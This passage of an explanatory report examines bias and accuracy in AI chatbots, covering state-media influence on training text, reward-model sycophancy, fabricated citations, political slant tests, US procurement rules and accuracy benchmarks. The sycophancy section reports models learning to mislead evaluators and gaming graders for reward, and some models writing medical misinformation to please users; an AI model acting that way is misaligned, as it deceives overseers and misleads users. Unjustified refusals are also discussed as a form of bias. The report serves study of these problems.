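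Some of the results fit the state-media explanation better than these alternatives. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, which ordinary national pride wouldn't predict, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. (The spillover was uneven, with the Chinese answer winning anywhere from 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons.)

The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The team put 4,941 questions about these countries' politics to four models, in English and in the local language. Where the press is less free, the local-language answers tended to favor the government more. In the countries with the freest press, they differed little from the English answers or were slightly harsher. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese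 instead of English for the comparison. But countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, so a correlation across 37 countries can't show that the press is the cause. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared, though Waight and colleagues report that the phrase test and both kinds of audit gave the same results with the newest models at publication.

A government can also influence a model by regulating its developer. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favorable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions. DeepSeek is a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, so the gap could come from its training text, deliberate post-training, or both. A company can also steer a model on its own initiative. xAI acknowledged that a change to its chatbot Grok had pushed it toward one political topic.

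Some developers try to keep state media out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes special filtering of Russian text. The developers cite a French government agency that exposed more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages, and a Latvian regulator's list of restricted Russian state media. They also filter by topic because, they argue, Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view, so even ordinary pages on certain subjects tend to repeat it.

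The Chinese results suggest that banning a list of sites would not be enough. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, and the wording had spread to the rest. Filtering by topic catches more of these copies, but it can't restore the criticism that censors kept from appearing. Removing the influence after training is even harder. Waight and colleagues, citing a study of truth and political bias in language models (Fulay et al., 2024), say that developers can't easily do it without damaging the model.

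### How ratings become rewards

Bias can also enter during post-training. Developers often use raters' choices between two answers to train a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score, r. The standard formula connects the scores with the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices.

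Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but answer A agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, and raters choose it over answer B 60% of the time. The reward model fits their choices when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which means r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The model therefore scores the agreeable answer about 0.41 points higher, though nobody told the raters to reward agreement.

Accuracy earns points in the same way, but only if raters notice it. On a subject they don't know well, they might choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 55% of the time, which makes correctness worth ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 points. If the advantages of agreement and correctness add together, a wrong answer that agrees with the user scores about 0.2 points higher than a correct one that doesn't.

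The next step, training the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, can turn the raters' mild preference for agreeable answers into a much stronger one in the chatbot. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, the optimal result of this training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If the chatbot started at 50:50 and β is 1, it ends at 60:40, which matches the raters' preference. If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that.

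This explains how ratings could produce sycophancy, and some experiments suggest that training on feedback does teach models to tailor their answers to whoever grades them. Naboulsi cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, though no one trained them to. Naboulsi also cites Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because it could earn rewards on them by cheating. They flagged "grader sycophancy" in the model's reasoning in 27% of attempts. Those tasks were unusually easy to exploit, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary training.

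Sycophancy differs from ignorance, and tests of finished models can separate the two. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports on illogical medical requests drawn from a list of 550 common drugs and their brand and generic names. The models did not reliably resist these requests and sometimes wrote medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the request as flawed. More medical text in pretraining would not fix that, because the models already had the relevant facts. The researchers recommend better tuning methods. Training on ratings could cause this behavior, but a model could also learn to go along with any request by imitating examples of obedient answers.

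### Fake citations before and after post-training

An invented reference might earn rewards for the same reason as an agreeable answer. To a rater who doesn't look it up, it seems as good as a real one. Naboulsi tested this idea with three families of open models, two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2. Each family includes the base model and three later versions, saved after fine-tuning on examples, after preference tuning, and at the end of post-training. Comparing these versions can show at which stage the fabrication begins.

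The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about works that do not exist. All 12 models answered every question under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in total. Software looked up the citations in five databases, and an AI judge with web access checked those the databases had not confirmed. Naboulsi registered the predictions and statistical tests before questioning any model.

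For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. The base models' rate was low largely because most of their answers cited nothing. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and the final version did so in 76%.

Most of the increase came at the first stage, fine-tuning on examples, which multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 10 relative to the base model. After preference tuning, the odds were about 17 times those of the base model, and the last stage did not raise them further. Fine-tuning on examples involves no comparison of better and worse answers, so a large part of the effect seems not to require raters. A model that learns from well-sourced examples that answers contain references, but not which references exist, will invent some.

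Fabrication rose about as steeply for famous works as for obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure works, where models would be most likely to invent references. When Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for famous works.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect, and training can't explain the difference because the model's internal numbers stay the same. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Longer answers have more room for references, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. About 45% of the post-trained models' answers to that prompt had fabricated citations, so length can't account for the remaining gap of 28 points.

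The size of these effects depends on the method used to check the citations. The database lookup had wrongly accepted some fakes as real, and Naboulsi corrected for this after registering the study. Under the original rules, the post-trained models' rate under the citation prompt was 57.2% instead of 73.7%, and the gap between the two long-answer prompts was 13 points instead of 28. Both versions support the same conclusion. The fall in the base models is less certain, because the rate for one model added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations, and Naboulsi has no explanation for the rise.

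Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation had the opposite effect. Across all 12 models, the share of answers containing a citation fell from 67.7% with the plain question to 31.9% with this instruction. Whoever writes a chatbot's standing instructions can therefore change how often it cites sources, and probably how often it invents citations, without retraining it.

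Naboulsi also tested whether real and fabricated citations differ in the smaller Tülu model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it produces each token. Given one real and one fabricated citation from questions it had not seen, a simple classifier trained on those numbers ranked the fabricated one as more suspect 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements could not do this at all. The difference in activations suggests that developers could build a tool to flag suspect citations, though Naboulsi cautions that it does not mean the model "knows" a reference is fake.

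As a stand-in for a reward model, Naboulsi used a program that judged answers by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu answers, then tested it on pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final version. It picked the final version in 86% of pairs, largely because that version cited more. Among pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one, it still picked the final version 79% of the time, but in many of those pairs one answer had a citation and the other had none.

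A careless judge would therefore reward the behavior that produces fake citations. The study contains no evidence about whether real developers' raters and reward models were that careless. It also leaves out commercial chatbots, because their developers do not release the base models needed for the comparison. Naboulsi points out that a model that just follows instructions would also produce more references when asked for them. To settle whether reward causes fabrication, researchers would have to train matching copies of a model under different rewards, perhaps one given for any citation and one given only for citations that exist.

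## Tests of political slant and the dispute over neutrality

Outsiders can measure the political slant in ChatGPT's or Claude's answers, but they can't retrain the models to find its cause. They give models political quizzes, ask people of both parties to rate the answers, compare responses to matching requests from opposite sides, and count the sources that answers cite. Most results show a left-leaning slant by American standards, but they differ on its size and on which models have it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

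### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a list of statements, and their answers place them on an economic scale and a social scale. The test has no neutral option, so a model that follows the instructions has to take a side. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave chatbots this quiz and one from the Pew Research Center that compares respondents with the American population.

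*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on psychometric scales with how they label news articles. Closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models anyone can download. The p-value was below 10⁻²⁵, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure its size. In the labeling task, the models often called neutral articles left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A person who sees neutral articles as left-leaning is usually to the right of them politically, so the labels don't follow from the psychometric scores in any obvious way.

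Röttger and colleagues object that questionnaire results are unstable. A model's apparent opinions change when researchers reword the question or let the model answer freely instead of picking an option. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly worry that giving a model a persona or fitting it into a ready-made typology can create effects that ordinary use would not.

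The part of the objection about forced choice does not apply to the other three methods, because they let the model write a normal answer. The part about wording still applies at least partly to all three, because somebody has to write the prompts, and different prompts might have produced different answers. It applies least to paired prompts, which vary the wording on purpose and measure what changes.

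### Ratings by people of both parties

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI models' answers. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed people the answers in head-to-head comparisons, without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

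An accurate answer can seem slanted when the facts favor one party. That is less of a problem here because Democrats had no partisan reason to complain and most of the questions were about values. The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. The figures therefore describe a model under particular instructions, and an operator could change them by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

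In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reused the questions for a Washington Post test of newer models. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

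Thirty words leaves room for about two sentences, so a model may omit the opposing side. Anthropic made roughly this complaint, saying that Claude normally has more space for context, but Gemini fitted both sides into the same limit. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. The Post had asked every question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. This repetition addresses random variation in the answers, but it doesn't test whether wording the questions differently would change them.

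### The same request from both sides

In a paired-prompt test, a model is given two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one to argue for Democratic health policy and one to argue for Republican health policy. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated the two sides unequally, whatever the merits of either policy.

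Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Even-handedness meant similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Far fewer responses acknowledged the opposing view. The share was highest for Opus 4.1, at 46%, and was 35% for Sonnet 4.5.

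The comparison favored Claude in one respect. Anthropic ran its own models with their public system prompt, which asks for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, though Gemini still came first. Using Claude as the grader seems to have mattered less. GPT-5, grading the same material, agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85%. However, two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Their largest disagreement was over Llama 4, which Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes partly to GPT-5 accepting responses that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

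The headline score also has no direction, so it can't separate scattered lopsidedness from a steady tilt toward one party.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five questions on a topic range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. Two of the border questions, for example, are worded as complaints, one about "racist border militarization" and the other about an invasion. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

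The older models' worst scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and the liberal ones shifted the answers more than the conservative ones. Sycophancy alone would presumably shift answers equally in both directions, so the difference suggests some political slant as well, unless the liberal questions were more provocative.

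OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative campaign group Media Research Center, rejects OpenAI's assurances and cites its own studies of the same models.

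Both companies tested how a model responds to political requests, while the Post tested the views it gives when asked an open question. A model could write equally good essays for and against the electoral college and still recommend abolishing it when asked what should happen to it. That may be why OpenAI's models look mildly uneven in Anthropic's test and heavily slanted in the Post's.

### The sources behind the answers

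Political slant can also come from the pages a chatbot retrieves. Two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described an audit in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. They took 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had covered. According to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited such a site, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

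ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8% (17 of 24 answers), and Grok the lowest, at 29.2% (7 of 24). Copilot and Claude differed by one answer. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts caution that the left-leaning sites publish far more often, which may explain the difference better than any preference in the chatbots. Because the questions came from the sites' own coverage, 48.2% isn't the rate for election questions in general.

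The Media Research Center's best-known figure is based on 97 licensing and similar agreements between five technology companies and media organizations. The group looked up the organizations in the ratings of AllSides, which places news outlets from left to right. NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025) reports that 59% were left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, but AllSides had rated only 39 of the 97. The published tallies are 21 on the left, 14 in the center and 2 on the right. These add up to 37, not 39, and 59% of 39 would be 23 outlets, not 21. Left-leaning outlets still outnumber right-leaning ones, but an agreement with a newspaper doesn't show how often a chatbot cites it or what the answer then claims.

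The Center and its allies also point to individual answers. Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest news about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and found that they said little or nothing about its own report on his crude Reddit posts. Without a comparison to a Republican in similar trouble, this result cannot show whether the chatbots favored a Democrat or just summarized the news badly.

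Counts of the sources a chatbot cites also need a baseline. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) cites earlier research in which Google's ordinary search results tended to show more left-leaning sources. A chatbot that draws on such results would reproduce their slant without adding to it.

### Slant beyond American politics

Several audits have checked whether chatbots cite foreign governments' media. In a study by Forum AI, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT in 35% of answers about foreign policy. The highest rates were 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked three chatbots 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan and told them to cite their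 sources. FDD (2026) reports state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers. That figure includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and would be lower if they were counted separately from Russia's *Pravda*.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), a test with NewsGuard, found that AI answers cite state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates similar to those of search engines in most cases. The chatbots also failed less often than the search results, where a failure meant repeating a false story as true, leaving a false premise unchallenged or, for a search engine, offering only links with false information. The citations of state media therefore probably reflect the web more than the chatbots. The friendlier answers about China's government that Waight and colleagues got by asking in Chinese are still the stronger evidence of national slant.

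A broader cultural slant is harder to measure. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that training data tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people. The usual tests would largely miss this slant because they define left and right by American disputes. Anthropic's evaluation concentrates on US politics, and OpenAI began with US English, though it reports early signs that bias takes similar forms elsewhere. The Post's test counts support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, but in Britain or Canada such support would hardly distinguish one party from another. An answer that seems balanced in Ohio may seem to a reader in Lagos or Jakarta to present only American views.

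### Four standards of neutrality

Tests of Grok have had very different results. It scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. In Forum AI's test, its answers leaned right when they were biased. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. The tests probably used different versions of Grok, and the testers also had different ideas of what a neutral answer would be.

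Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer depends partly on facts, above all whether executions deter murder, and partly on value judgments about whether anyone deserves to die for a crime and how much risk of executing an innocent person is acceptable.

One standard is equal treatment, under which the chatbot presents the cases for and against with the same care and helps equally well with an essay for either side. This suits the question of whether a punishment is deserved, but it works badly for the question of whether it deters crime if the research points one way, because equal space would make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments both for and against.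 No other model in the Post's test offered an argument for conquest, and many people would not call this omission a lapse in neutrality.

If the chatbot instead follows expert consensus, it reports what most researchers conclude about whether executions deter murder, even if they conclude that the evidence can't settle the question. This is the natural standard for facts, but criminologists have no special authority on whether a murderer deserves to die. If most of them oppose executions, a chatbot that passed on that judgment along with their findings would be taking a side while appearing only to report expert knowledge.

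Judging neutrality by public opinion gives a definite answer on the death penalty, at least in the United States. Most Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, so the OpenAI and DeepSeek models that argued against it took the minority position. But a poll can't establish whether executions deter anyone. The answer also depends on place and date, so the same chatbot would have to favor executions in Texas and oppose them in a country where most people are against them. A weaker version of the standard uses public opinion only to decide which views deserve space. Anthropic suggests something similar for its own test, saying that an ideal version might give more weight to topics the public cares about.

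Finally, the chatbot can refuse to take sides. It might decline to answer, which would also withhold the evidence on deterrence. Both companies count unjustified refusals as bias, and Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's test, at 9%. The chatbot might instead set out the evidence and the main moral arguments without giving a verdict. Many scholars reply that no answer is neutral, because middle positions are also positions and tend to benefit the stronger side. On the death penalty, an answer that changes nobody's mind leaves existing law in place. That is a fair point about effects, but a reader who wants to decide for herself can still have good reason to prefer an answer without a verdict.

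The most workable approach is probably for AI systems to follow expert consensus on facts and treat different values equally. Hall similarly describes political questions as facts with the reader's values added, and the companies' stated aims are close to this approach. In the study he ran with Westwood and Grimmer, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But partisans also dispute the facts. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) concludes that no chatbot could give neutral answers that satisfy everyone.

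Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a way around the dispute in 2023: keep the default as neutral as possible and let users adjust it, since "neutral" means different things to different people. Some users already do the adjusting themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, so as to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude's answer recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. By the standard of equal treatment this is acceptable if one of Pratt's supporters would have got equally useful advice. By the standard of not taking sides it isn't, though the user had chosen the side before she asked. (Whether such answers change votes is a separate question, which takes experiments on people.)

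### The executive order of July 2025

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs US agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), the only dogma the order names.

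President Trump's examples mix facts with values. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which is a historical error. Another produced the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgment.

The neutrality principle has two large gaps. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, so it may not cover a slant that a model absorbed from its training text. It also allows such judgments if the user prompts them or can readily see them, and a vendor can make them visible enough by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results.

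The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting biased output. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the memo mainly requires disclosure and bans no particular model.

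In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticizes the administration for not explaining how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. Democrats feared that the order would push chatbots to the right. The Media Research Center wanted the order to reach further, and asked OMB whether the companies' agreements with left-leaning media violated it. Companies that sell to the government, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, criticized a draft contract clause, and its "unbiased AI principles" were one source of complaint (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

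The General Services Administration (GSA), which wrote that clause, backed down on much of it. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version that took effect on October 19, 2026 drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could cover almost anything, and may suspend a model at any time.

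Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and reject its maker (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

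The order remains in force. On October 20, a day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for applying the two principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). GSA still has to put its clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. The OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

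## Accuracy tests: question sets and audits of live products

It is easier to check whether an AI system names the right Pope than whether its answer on the death penalty is neutral. Researchers test factual accuracy in two main ways. Some give a model a fixed set of questions, usually without web search, and compare its answers with a key. Others audit live products such as ChatGPT or Gemini by typing in questions as a customer would and having journalists or fact-checkers judge the answers. Failure rates published in late 2025 and 2026 range from under 5% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

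### Questions answered from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of specialist knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

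The model has no web search and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, the three main scores are:

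accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so 79 − 67 = 12% of its answers are wrong. Another 9% are partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of responses other than correct answers that are wrong, is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. Both published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The lowest rate on the list is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

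About one in eight of Fable's answers are false, though a reader could easily take 57% to mean that more than half are. Gemini 4 Carbon gives even fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would be among the top three. The table assumes 60% for illustration, and adds two older models from the results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025. The figures are per 100 questions, and I calculated the number of wrong answers from the published scores.

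| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (late 2026), if 60% accurate | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 58 | 4% |

Which of the two newer models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable leads by 67 to 58. If each wrong answer subtracts two points, Gemini leads by 57 to 55, and if it subtracts three, Gemini leads by 55 to 43. Someone preparing a pub quiz would probably prefer Fable, while a nurse looking up a dose might prefer Gemini because it abstains more often.

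The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of progress. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from 31 to 12 per 100 questions, yet the rate rose from 49% to 57%, because the number of questions without a fully correct answer fell even faster. A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and abstaining on most of the rest. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate in the late-2026 list, at 8%. The net score has a similar weakness when the questions are hard enough. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 in 2025.

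Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The change of question set can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%. The fall fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because tests reward guessing, though it doesn't show what Google changed.

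Most people use chatbots that can search the web, which helps a great deal with questions like these. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models scored between 60% and 84% on Google's FACTS tests when they could search. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% on the memory test and 73.2% on the search test, while GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%. The two tests use different questions, so search may not account for the whole gain. Low memory scores can also reflect caution. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, declined to answer 45% of the memory questions.

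### Claims that need a source

Some older tests have become too easy to be useful now that models can use search. With search, GPT-5 scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, and about 3% of the test's answer key may be wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions about law, medicine, academic research or programming. After the model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

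The model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A checking program then picks up to five claims from each answer and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. (For programming, it looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and counts whole answers instead of claims.)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. These hallucination rates are shares of all the claims or answers checked, so they aren't comparable with Fable's 57%, which leaves out correct answers. The hallucination rates also include true statements attributed to the wrong source.

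Search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that the models often couldn't open PDFs and had to work from whatever else the search returned.

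Readers can easily miss this kind of error because the link works and the title looks right. Two postgraduate students checked the program's verdicts on about 120 claims by hand, which took about ten hours, or five minutes per claim. Their agreed verdicts matched the program's on 97% of references, but on only 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments, so some of the disputed cases were probably unclear.

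Some error rates rose with search, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming. Errors in the three fields with citations also became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, apparently because the model builds on its own earlier text. In programming, later answers had fewer errors because the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

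In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers that were either obscure or invented. The models abstained more often on the invented ones. The training text probably contains a few traces of an obscure painting, enough to give a guess some chance of being right, but none of an invented one. If that explains the difference, users are at greater risk of being misled when they ask about something real but little known than when they ask about something that doesn't exist.

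### Easy questions asked many times

A single try can also make a chatbot look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures how consistently models get easy questions right. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. Most questions include a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

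Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of getting all 16 right was only 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%.

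If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is much higher because its errors are concentrated on the same few questions. This makes Astra more consistent, but it also means that asking it again will rarely expose a mistake. Other models are less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

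About 73% of the wrong answers on the test came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. The test has little to do with history or medicine. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

Four people tried one question from each group, and a question was kept only if at least three of them solved it. Even on those questions, the average person was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the leading models scored on a single try. The models' mistakes are still a problem for users, who can't easily predict which simple questions a system that is good at hard ones will get wrong.

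### Audits of answers about the news

In the largest audit of live products, run by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%.

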